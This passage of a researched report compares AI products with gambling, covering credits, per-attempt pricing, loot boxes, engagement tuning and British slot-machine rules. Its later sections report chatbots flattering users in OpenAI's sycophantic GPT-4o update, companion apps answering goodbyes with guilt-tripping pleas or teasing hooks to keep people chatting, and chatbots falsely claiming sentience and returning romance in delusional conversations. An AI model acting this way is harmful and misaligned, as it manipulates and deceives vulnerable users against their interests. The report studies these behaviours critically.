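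The illustrator may also use the extra speed to be fussier. If they keep going until they get a picture that comes up once in 20 attempts, the search takes 200 seconds again. They may get a much better picture in the same time, so this would not be compulsive use in itself. Roleplay is closer to gambling, because it has no finished product that a faster chatbot could deliver sooner.

Slower agents could still make the working day longer and more fragmented if people fill the wait with more requests. A developer who starts a 40-minute run at eleven at night could go to bed, but could also wait up for the result or start three more runs. Some participants in METR's second experiment worked on other things while an agent was running. The roulette players also spent more time on the slower game, although they gambled less.

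An experiment could test this by randomly giving people a fast or slow version of the same AI product, with equally good results, and letting them stop whenever they liked. Some would have a fixed task, and others would roleplay or make pictures for fun. Over several weeks, the researchers would measure total time, sleep, failed attempts to stop and how often people continued after accepting a result. With coding agents, they could also compare delivering each result as soon as it is ready to delivering results together at a set time.

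Nobody appears to have published such a study. AI companies could start with their own records, since response times vary with how busy their servers are. But servers are busiest at particular times of day, when people may be using the product for different reasons. Assigning response times at random would therefore give a much clearer answer.

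## Paying by the credit

Makers of gambling machines and video games used credits long before AI companies did, and critics have for years suspected that people spend credits more readily than money. AI companies also have to decide who pays for a failed attempt, and that decision affects how much they gain from improving their product.

### From money to credits

On a one-cent gambling machine, a $20 note becomes 2,000 credits, and betting one cent on each of 20 lines costs 20 credits. Liquor & Gaming NSW's *Evaluation of the cashless gaming trial at Wests New Lambton* notes that researchers have worried for decades that credits, tickets and chips make gamblers lose sight of what their bets are worth.

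Many video games have their own currencies. In *Getting Played* (2024), the Norwegian consumer council Forbrukerrådet compares paying with them to shopping at a grocery store where customers must first exchange money for cards loaded with "SuperPoints". The practices it criticises include hiding real-money prices, selling currency in bundles, using several layers of currency and offering no refunds.

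Bundles of AI credits can have the same effect. Suppose a video service sells 100 credits for $10 and charges 30 credits per clip. A user who buys one pack can make three clips and has 10 credits left, which cost $1 but are too few for another clip. To use up every credit, the user would have to buy three packs and make ten clips.

Gamblers can cash out their remaining credits at full value. In that respect, AI credits without refunds are less like money than gambling credits are, and more like game currency.

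### Whether credits increase spending

Most of the evidence compares cash with cards and other cashless payments. Schomburgk, Belli and Hoffmann (2024), in *Less cash, more splash?*, combined 392 results from 71 papers and found that people spend slightly more when they don't use cash, by an average of 0.135 standard deviations. If spending followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen cashless payer would spend more than a randomly chosen cash payer about 54% of the time.

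Some well-known experiments found much larger effects. In one auction of sports tickets, described by Liquor & Gaming NSW, people paying by credit card bid 64% more than people paying in cash. But the effect has generally weakened over the years, perhaps because people have got used to paying without cash.

The usual explanation is that handing over cash is mildly painful and other ways of paying hurt less. If so, people should spend more when paying by phone than by card, because a phone payment is less like handing over cash. Schomburgk and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in spending between more and less visible payment methods.

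Few AI users would pay in cash anyway, so it matters more whether credits increase spending more than cards do. An experiment with 753 people in Britain tested something close to this by asking them the most they would pay for various chances of winning £1. Those using tokens worth £1 each offered about 4 pence more on average than those using pounds. When 100 tokens were worth £1, offers did not differ significantly from those in pounds, apparently because the bigger numbers made the price seem higher. Awkward exchange rates of 93 or 107 tokens to the pound made no clear further difference.

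An AI product that sells credits by the hundred is more like the second case, so this experiment gives little reason to think its credits increase spending. Telling people the exchange rate may not help them. *Leveraging the Numerosity Effect to Influence Perceived Expensiveness of Virtual Items* reports that players thought an item priced at a large number was more expensive when they weren't thinking about the exchange rate, but cheaper when the rate was prominent. Showing the price in dollars on the "generate" button would spare users the conversion.

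In a survey of 615 gamblers described by Liquor & Gaming NSW, 85% said it would be easy to spend more than they intended with cashless payment, compared with 30% for cash. However, many of the questions were hypothetical. When a club in New South Wales let people use a phone app to load money onto up to 144 machines, the app had little effect on how they played and may have helped them keep track of their spending.

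That trial was a weak test because people could still use cash and tickets and tended to go back to them. Another trial in the state attracted 243 sign-ups but only 14 "genuine and active" users, according to *Roadmap for gaming reform*. *Towards an Active Role of Financial Institutions in Preventing Problem Gambling* also describes the evidence as inconsistent on whether cashless payment worsens harmful gambling.

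Making payment less convenient can reduce gambling. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a study in which about 60,000 adolescents played slot machines 20% less often after a ban on machines that accept banknotes. In another study, limiting machines to notes of $20 or less made no difference. For AI products, what the credits are called may therefore matter less than whether the balance refills automatically or the user has to stop and buy more.

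### Loot boxes and problem gambling

A loot box is a package of random items that players can buy in a video game, often with the game's own currency. Buying one is the closest well-studied parallel to paying for an unpredictable AI output.

People with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes. In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, a large early survey, typical spending ranged from roughly $5 among gamers without a gambling problem to roughly $30 among problem gamblers. The severity of people's gambling problems accounted for about 5% of the variation in their loot-box spending (η² = 0.054).

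Many people in that survey may have taken part because they had strong opinions about loot boxes. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who did not know what the study was about, and found almost the same effect (0.051). The link was stronger among the older teenagers in *Adolescents and loot boxes* (0.120). The teenagers who had bought loot boxes in the previous month scored more than twice as high on problem gambling as those who had not.

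Researchers now disagree mostly about the cause. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling problems, or people with gambling problems might be drawn to loot boxes because they resemble gambling. A third possibility is that problem gamblers overspend on games in general.

*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* tested the third explanation when the game *Heroes of the Storm* stopped selling loot boxes. Problem gamblers then spent significantly less in the game. They would have had little reason to do so if they overspent on everything. But the drop was no longer statistically significant in one analysis that corrected for the number of tests, and without that correction low-risk gamblers also appeared to spend less.

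*Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* (Petrova, 2026) describes a recent Canadian study by Hyoun S. Kim and others, who surveyed 3,709 adults who played video games and gambled at least monthly. Over half of those who bought loot boxes met the criteria for moderate-risk or problem gambling, compared with about a fifth of those who did not. The link remained after the researchers accounted for other kinds of gambling, and only gambling machines were more strongly linked to problem gambling. But everyone in the study already gambled, and a single survey can't show whether the loot box buying or the problem gambling came first.

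Studies that follow people over time are more informative. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* found that gambling-like purchases in games or exposure to gambling adverts predicted later gambling problems in all five studies of adolescents. Among adults, two of four studies found a path from gaming to gambling. Two studies also looked for the reverse path and did not find it.

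This is some evidence that loot boxes contribute to gambling problems, at least among teenagers. But impulsive teenagers might buy loot boxes first and start betting later only because betting sites are harder for them to use. In *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, a survey that included 1,495 loot-box buyers, riskier loot-box use was indeed associated with greater impulsivity.

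Nobody appears to have tested whether people with gambling problems spend more on AI credits. Image generators may attract them if the appeal of loot boxes is paying for a chance at something good, but less so if the appeal is the prize's rarity and status, since most AI outputs offer little of either. A companion app that sold random draws of characters or collectable cards would be selling loot boxes, so the loot box research would apply to it directly. For other products, researchers could copy the *Heroes of the Storm* study when a company replaces credits with a flat fee, and see whether problem gamblers cut back more than other users.

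Companies can also make products with random outcomes seem better value than they are. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 802 people in which sellers could hide a lottery's odds or show buyers a selection of rare successes. More than 80% of sellers used at least one of these tactics, and buyers became more optimistic and were willing to pay more.

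A gallery of an image generator's best pictures that doesn't show how many attempts they took gives users much the same impression. An AI company cannot state its hit rate as exactly as a game company can state loot box odds, because the rate varies with the prompt and the user. But it could publish the share of outputs that users download.

### What each attempt costs

A gambler knows the stake before pressing the button. AI users also know the price in advance if the product charges a fixed number of credits per picture. But if it charges by the amount of computation, as many coding tools do, they learn the cost only once the work is finished.

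In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tracked how many tokens 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains used with coding agents over five weeks. Model providers charge for every token sent and received, whether or not the engineer uses the code. Most of the tokens were earlier text that the agent sent to the model again at each step. A typical call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

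Long sessions can therefore become expensive quickly. If each message and its reply add 1,000 tokens and the software resends the whole conversation every time, ten messages use 55,000 tokens and twenty use 210,000, nearly four times as many. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill usually grows more slowly than this.

Failed attempts may also cost more than successful ones, whereas a slot machine costs the same to play whether the player wins or loses. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed tests of coding agents in which failed attempts used more computation on average, partly because the agents reread the same files and repeated steps that had not worked.

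Many products instead sell a monthly subscription with a usage limit. Within the limit, another attempt costs no extra money. When the user reaches the limit, the company can stop them, slow the product down, switch to a weaker model or sell more credits. Selling more credits is the closest to how a gambling machine works, especially if the product offers them in the middle of a task.

### Who gains from a higher hit rate

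If a video service charges $0.20 per attempt and a quarter of its clips are acceptable, an acceptable clip takes four attempts and costs $0.80 on average. If half are acceptable, the average cost is $0.40. Luck matters more when fewer clips are acceptable. A user has about a 6% chance of spending $2 without getting an acceptable clip when a quarter are acceptable, but only a 0.1% chance when half are.

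Whether the company gains or loses money depends on how it charges. Suppose each attempt costs it $0.08 to run and a user wants 50 acceptable clips a month.

| Pricing | User pays, 25% hit rate | Seller's profit, 25% hit rate | User pays, 50% hit rate | Seller's profit, 50% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 per attempt | $40 | $24 | $20 | $12 |
| $20 flat subscription | $20 | $4 | $20 | $12 |
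| $0.80 per accepted clip | $40 | $24 | $40 | $32 |

When the seller charges per attempt, improving the product halves the seller's profit from this user. The user would have to want 100 clips instead of 50 to make up the difference. That could easily happen, since the price of an acceptable clip has also halved.

With a flat subscription, the company earns more from this user when the product improves, because the user needs fewer attempts and each attempt costs the company money. If the user responded to the better product by making 100 acceptable clips, the profit would fall back to $4. A casino, by contrast, earns more on average from every extra bet. A subscription company may still encourage heavy use if that makes people less likely to cancel.

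Charging only for accepted clips gives the seller the best reason to raise the hit rate, but it is hard to enforce. A user could reject a clip and keep a copy. The company could count each download as an acceptance, but people often notice faults only after downloading.

Selling attempts in sets also raises the average price of an acceptable clip. If the same service sold only sets of four for $0.80, a user would need 1.46 sets on average to get at least one acceptable clip, at a cost of $1.17 instead of $0.80. Some of the extra money pays for clips the user did not need, although a few users will be glad to have a choice.

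Competition should limit a company's temptation to keep its hit rate low. If a rival charges the same price per attempt and succeeds twice as often, the weaker service has to halve its price to match the rival's price per success. The rapid rise in AI agents' success rates since 2025 also suggests that companies are trying hard to improve their products, even if they lose revenue from repeat attempts.

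But competition works less well if customers can't tell which product is better. Someone who tries each service eight times, for $3.20 in total, still has about a one in five chance of getting at least as many acceptable clips from the service with the 25% hit rate as from the one with 50%. Prepaid credits also discourage switching, because customers who leave lose any they haven't used.

### Allowances that expire

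bensadik, in *Just one more prompt*, an essay about coding agents, describes people who plan their work around the time their credits reset. It says that Andrej Karpathy, who coined the term "vibe coding", admitted on a podcast to panicking when he has credits left near the end of the month and rushing to use them. Another person drove 76 minutes at night to fetch a laptop because they couldn't stand being away from their credits.

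The behavior in these stories may have a different cause from what keeps a gambler at a machine, though it sounds compulsive. One possible cause is the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it. Suppose a user has a $20 plan for 100 pictures and 30 of them left on the last evening of the month. The user has already spent the $6 those pictures seem to be worth and can't get it back. Making them is sensible if the user wants more pictures, since they cost nothing extra, but staying up to avoid wasting $6 is a mistake if the user would rather be asleep.

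A gambler who chases losses has to stake new money and, on average, loses more with each bet, while someone using up an allowance risks only time and sleep. The sunk-cost effect doesn't depend on chance either. People could feel the same pressure to keep eating at a prepaid buffet, even though they know exactly what the food is like.

The two causes should produce different patterns of use. If people mainly want to avoid waste, they should use a product most heavily just before their allowance expires, and the rush should disappear if unused credits carry over to the next month. Unpredictable results give people no special reason to hurry before a deadline. AI companies could check this in their own records. They could also give some users free credits with the same expiry date, since those users would have no cost to recover.

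How often an allowance resets could matter too. A monthly plan has 12 deadlines a year, while one that resets every five hours has 1,752, including some in the middle of the night. But shorter periods leave less to waste each time and stop people from using up a whole month's allowance in one weekend.

A limit can also help people stop. bensadik suggests that a cheaper plan can act as an off-switch and that the people who burn out worst tend to have unlimited plans. One person in the essay lost 88 hours of sleep in two weeks when their usage limit doubled. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the idea that the limit was the main thing that made some people stop.

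### What developers say about cost and limits

The best recent survey is less worrying. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 76% agreed that the agents justified their cost, and 72% said the agents made coding more enjoyable. Only 9% said that cost and usage limits did not affect how they used agents, and 39% reported hitting usage limits before finishing a task.

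A developer may hit a limit just because it is low or the task is large, so hitting one does not show a loss of control. But a limit reached mid-task is a poor stopping point, since it leaves the developer with unfinished work and perhaps a reason to return as soon as the allowance resets.

Many of these developers seemed to manage their spending deliberately. Nearly three quarters matched the model to the difficulty of the task. Free-plan users were more likely than others to use different models for different stages of their work (57% compared with 31%), possibly to make their allowance last. This would be surprising if credits had made people forget the cost.

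Failures also seemed to put developers off. The more often they got plausible but incorrect output, the less they agreed that agents were worth the money (a correlation of −0.26), and the same was true of 10 of the other 11 problems in the survey. One might expect occasional failures to make a product more appealing if it works like a slot machine. However, people can keep using something they consider poor value, as many gamblers do.

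The survey can't show how common token anxiety is. It included only people who currently used agents, so it missed anyone who had quit because of the cost or because they couldn't control their use. More than half of the respondents were recruited through social media posts and referrals. Someone who gets excellent value from an agent may still lose sleep over it.

Many developers also aren't spending their own money. At JetBrains, where the company paid, heavy spending did not reliably mean more finished work. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, they made only about 10% more commits (saved sets of code changes). Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers used 39 to 240 times as many tokens in the heavy-use weeks as in the light-use ones. Some of the difference probably reflects useful work that commits don't measure, since employees also used agents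 for research, analysis and planning.

Some employers encourage high spending. Agarwal and colleagues report that Salesforce set minimum monthly targets for its engineers, and that a Meta employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens. An engineer who keeps agents running all evening to meet such a target might look like a compulsive user in the company's records, but would probably stop if the company dropped the target.

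## Products tuned to lengthen use

An AI company can also train, test or design its product to make people use it more often or for longer, which is called engagement tuning. A team can do this by choosing a measure of success, such as the length of conversations, and repeatedly releasing whichever version scores best, even if nobody involved wants users to lose control.

### How Chai Research lengthened conversations

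Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these bots more engaging. The researchers assumed that people would talk longer to a chatbot they found captivating and return to it more often, so they measured how many messages people sent per conversation and what share of new users returned on later days.

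The researchers drew their training data from users' ordinary behaviour. They labelled a reply engaging if the user kept talking after it and unengaging if the conversation ended there. They then trained a reward model, a program that scores replies, to predict these labels. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the app showed only the highest-scoring one.

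The researchers ran A/B tests, comparing randomly chosen groups of users with and without a reward model. One reward model trained on 12 million examples made conversations 51% longer, and the largest increase was about 70%. In a 30-day test, they compared reward models that predicted different things.

| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Share of replies regenerated | Users returning on day 30 |
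|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have returned on day 30, a 30% increase means that 13 did.

The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of an older chatbot called Zo, similarly found that people who had very long sessions tended to have fewer sessions. A company that wants more "engagement" therefore has to decide whether it wants longer conversations or more frequent ones.

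The slot machine comparison fits Chai's results poorly in one respect. A casino profits when a player spins again, but Irvine and colleagues treated a user's request to regenerate a response as a sign of failure. They brought more people back with a chatbot that needed fewer attempts at a response.

The researchers also found that adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay by 6%. This is some evidence that faster chatbots lengthen use, although the researchers counted messages and did not look at lost sleep or failed attempts to stop.

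None of these measures can distinguish a user enjoying a conversation from one struggling to end it, because both produce the same label. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up from Chai, measured engagement by average time spent per visiting user, which cannot distinguish them either.

### Meta's weekly tests

Meta has since done this on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to the paper, these models were "optimized directly for product engagement metrics".

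For each version, annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The researchers trained reward models on these choices and used those models to train the chatbot. They then gave the new version to a random group of users for seven days and measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and, among those who used them at all, how much they used them (depth).

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased both breadth and depth of use. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Small gains compound, so seven successive increases of 5% would raise use by 41%. One version that increased breadth by 2.1% let characters send pictures without being asked, among other changes.

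A reward model scored the eighth version's replies higher than the previous version's 71% of the time, but depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the chatbot too heavily on the reward model's scores, which no longer matched what users found engaging. They now treat an unusually high score as a warning.

This safeguard catches tuning that fails to increase use, but it would miss tuning that increases use by making some people compulsive. The researchers also tracked needless refusals, preachy replies and the number of emojis, but they report no measures of lost sleep or trouble stopping. A week is also too short to reveal most of the harms people described on Reddit.

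Tuning for users' approval can even make a chatbot end conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another test, in which researchers trained a model to attract "love" reactions. The most heavily trained version got 28% more of them but also began ending conversations unnecessarily. Nie and colleagues suggest a likely reason. They found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people are saying thanks and good night, so a model trained on such reactions could learn to end conversations too soon.

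### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

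OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The update then passed most of its tests. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. It has since promised to block releases over this kind of behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

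There is little reason to doubt that OpenAI meant to make ChatGPT better. The sycophantic version is weak evidence that the company was tuning ChatGPT to lengthen use, because thumbs-up ratings measure approval rather than time spent, and OpenAI gave no figures on whether people talked to that version for longer. Flattery may keep some people talking and irritate others into leaving.

### When users say goodbye

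People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which lets the chatbot reply with a message urging them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations across three chatbots, and more often in longer conversations.

The researchers then tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They judged the companion's final reply emotionally manipulative in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average excluding Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

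Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let people leave, but it is less clear why the others don't. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for such replies or they emerged from training. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with randomly selected popular characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators wanted them to be. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its work on lengthening conversations is the best documented.

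To test whether these replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones copied from the apps. People could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

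| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

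All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. The paper's widely quoted claim of an increase of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the time people spent in the chat. That is far from compulsive use, although it would add up to about eight hours a year for someone who stayed that much longer every day.

The researchers asked people how the reply had made them feel. Curiosity helped explain why the promise of "one more thing" kept them chatting. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they wrote quick rebukes. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three quarters of people said again that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it.

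Participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended, so these explanations are less certain than the effect. They were also paid to talk to a chatbot they had not chosen. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel more guilt, or might have learned to ignore its pleas.

The promise of "one more thing" is close to what Schüll calls teasing, since the chatbot offers something and holds it back. It also carries little commercial risk. People who read it were no more likely to want to quit the app than people who read a neutral goodbye, whereas replies in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm or pleaded not to be abandoned put many people off. Customers' complaints may therefore lead companies to remove the crudest replies but keep the most effective one. An A/B test that counted only messages would also favour it.

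### Deleting an account and being called back

Companion apps can also make it harder to leave for good. Character.AI has warned people who were about to delete their accounts that they would lose their chats, the love they had shared and their memories together. It is reasonable to warn people that deletion will erase their data, but mentioning love only adds emotional pressure.

Some companions also message users first, as Shen and Yoon found with Character.AI. A lonely person might welcome such a message, but someone trying to cut down has to decide again not to open the app, at a time they didn't choose. There seems to be no public evidence on how often deletion warnings or unprompted messages contribute to compulsive use.

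### Romance in delusional conversations

Some people have developed delusions while using chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Some people believed they had made great scientific discoveries, and others believed their chatbot was conscious. One person died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

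The researchers used another language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. They then estimated how many messages were left in a conversation after each kind of message, allowing for how far through the conversation it came. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average as after other messages. It was over 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

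In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest too and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

These figures do not prove that romantic messages made people talk for longer. Suppose a person's romantic roleplays last 200 messages and their recipe chats last 20. Halfway through, the roleplay has 100 messages left and the recipe chat has 10. Romantic messages would predict a much longer conversation even if removing them would not shorten the roleplay. A person already strongly attached to a chatbot may both talk for longer and say more romantic things.

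Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations and call for research on causes, but in their conclusion they go further and write that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations. They also had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without harm. Their labelling tool was unreliable for some kinds of message, such as those in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities.

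An AI company could test the causal claim by making a chatbot less romantic for a random group of users and comparing how long they and other users talked. It would need to watch for distress, because some users react badly when a companion suddenly changes. Meta's weekly tests show that companies already have the tools to run such an experiment.

### A catalogue of dark patterns

Clingy goodbyes are an example of a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users against their own interests. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, list 37 such patterns for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. They group them into five areas:

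- collecting and keeping more personal data than users expect
- misleading users about facts or about what the chatbot is
- keeping users engaged for longer than they intended
- creating a false social or emotional connection
- pressing users to spend money

The patterns most relevant to compulsive use include prolonging conversations, turning use into a game and behaving unpredictably. Joshi and colleagues also criticise a ChatGPT break reminder because its button to keep chatting is more prominent than the option to stop.

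To compile the list, the researchers collected dark patterns from earlier work on other technologies, asked which could apply to chatbots, and added examples from news reports and their own tests. This is a good way to find designs that deserve attention, but it cannot show how common they are or how much they affect people.

Some of the examples are debatable. Joshi and colleagues class it as a dark pattern when ChatGPT and Claude ask for a room's dimensions after a user asks about furniture. They accept that such questions can be helpful, and this one seems necessary for recommending a sofa that fits, even though it may lengthen the conversation.

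They also point out that a chatbot's dark patterns may come from its training without a designer intending them. Someone has to design a misleading button on an ordinary website, but a chatbot generates each new reply itself, so its developers may not know that it responds to goodbyes with pleas to stay until they test for it.

### A relationship instead of a game

Slot machine designers also try to increase "time on device", but they do it by varying the game's speed, sounds, prizes and near misses. Casinos may use staff and loyalty schemes to build relationships with regular customers, but the machine itself doesn't display messages saying it misses them.

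Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for manipulation that relies on a product's humanlike qualities. The term probably describes the risk from companion chatbots better than the slot machine comparison does. A chatbot's plea not to leave works through people's reluctance to be rude or to hurt someone, which many apparently feel even towards software. It would work the same way if the chatbot made it every time, so it doesn't need the unpredictable rewards that slot machines use.

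The difference also affects who is at risk. Several of the gamblers Schüll interviewed played machines to get away from people, whereas many of the Reddit users attached to companion chatbots were lonely. Making replies more predictable would do little to help someone who keeps talking to a chatbot because they believe it loves them.

Engagement tuning is the stronger parallel with gambling. In both industries, designers can watch what large numbers of customers do and keep the features that prolong use, without having to know why those features work.

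### Whether companies want people to stay longer

Moore and colleagues report that chatbot providers often deny optimising for time spent. In August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left ChatGPT having done what they came to do. It said it also looked at whether they came back each day, week or month.

Such statements are more believable when customers pay a flat fee, because each reply costs the company money. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, each reply costs the company one cent, and a user who sends 500 messages a month stays for ten months. The company earns $15 a month, or $150 in total. If tuning doubles the number of messages, the company earns only $10 a month, and the user has to stay for 15 months for it to earn the same $150.

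Tuning a product to lengthen use pays off more directly if the company sells advertising or extra features. If each message earns two cents from adverts and costs one cent to produce, every additional message is profitable. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed adverts when De Freitas and colleagues tested them. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies to goodbyes, but Chai had the lowest apart from Flourish, so advertising alone does not explain the differences between apps.

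A company that promises not to maximise time spent can still tune its product for other kinds of engagement, such as return visits. In Chai's 30-day test, one reward model raised the number of returning users by 25% while making conversations only 4% longer. A company with a similar result could truthfully say that it had not tried to lengthen conversations. People may return because the product is useful, as OpenAI interprets return visits, but compulsive users also come back every day.

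Meta's researchers describe optimising their characters for engagement. OpenAI's position is harder to check. Its account of the sycophancy update lists "usage patterns" among the results it examines in A/B tests, alongside ratings and users' preferences between replies. This does not prove that OpenAI rewards longer use, because a company also needs usage data to notice when an update has made its product worse. OpenAI could make its claim easier to believe by publishing how much weight it gives usage data when choosing between two versions, and whether it has ever rejected one because people used it too much.

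## Design rules for gambling machines applied to AI

Governments often try to reduce gambling harm by changing a product for all users, without identifying who has a problem. Britain's rules for online slot machines are a useful model to test on AI because they cover speed, automatic play, losses disguised as wins and the price of each play.

### Britain's rules for online slots

The Gambling Commission (2021) announced the first of these rules in February 2021 and gave companies until 31 October to comply. It focused on slots because the average slots player spent £67 a month on them, compared with £45 for betting on real events and £36 for casino products. The Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* lists the rules it later extended to other online casino games.

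| Rule | Online slots | Other online casino games |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per game | 2.5 seconds, from October 2021 | 5 seconds, from January 2025 (except poker between players) |
| No autoplay | From October 2021 | From January 2025 |
| No turbo or "slam stop" features | From October 2021 | From January 2025 |
| No celebrating payouts that are no bigger than the stake | From October 2021 | From January 2025 |
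| Maximum stake per game | £5 from 9 April 2025; £2 for ages 18 to 24 from 21 May 2025 | No equivalent limit |

Players must also press the button for each spin, and holding it down must not start another. Turbo modes show the result sooner, and a slam stop lets the player halt the reels early. After a disguised loss, a game can still show the amount and make a brief sound, but it cannot use the sounds or pictures that go with a win.

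The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* also contain a more general rule that gambling products must not encourage customers to chase losses, raise their stakes or continue after they have indicated that they want to stop. For example, a company must not offer a free game to someone who has chosen to leave, or automatically buy more chips for a poker player who runs out.

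According to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*, the stake limit covers everything a player bets within one game. A 27-year-old who stakes £2 can add up to £3 more before the game ends. In its *Government response to consultation* (2024), Britain's culture department, DCMS, justifies the limits partly by the particular risks of high-stakes play.

Players can still lose a lot within these limits. One spin every 2.5 seconds makes 1,440 spins an hour. At £5 a spin and a return to player of 95%, the average loss would be £360 an hour, or £144 at the £2 limit.

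Similar rules are reaching physical machines more slowly. *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Britain will ban turbo and slam-stop features on one broad category of new machines but exempt those already in use.

### How play changed in Britain

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compares the six months before the October 2021 deadline with the six months after, using data from some of the largest gambling companies.

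| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Slots sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The Commission concluded that play had become less intense, and the average session did fall from about 182 spins to 155. But there were many more sessions, so total spins rose, as did the number of sessions longer than an hour (by about 6%). Splitting one long evening into two shorter sessions would look like an improvement in these figures.

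The Commission also surveyed around 300 slots players in September 2021 and another 300 or so in March 2022. The share who said they played several slots at once fell from 31% to 22%, while the share reporting a recent gambling binge was 33% both times. The survey covered people who had played in the past year, so some of the March answers may describe play before the rules took effect.

This is weak evidence about what the rules achieved. The Commission had no comparison group, the pandemic was still affecting how people gambled, and some companies had already changed their games or capped stakes voluntarily. The Commission also introduced several rules at once, so nobody can tell whether slower spins, the autoplay ban or quieter losses each made a difference. Vixio's *UK Slot Design Limits Questionable, Says Panel* (2022) reports that people involved in British gambling thought the rules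 had done little to limit harm but might have made the games more fun.

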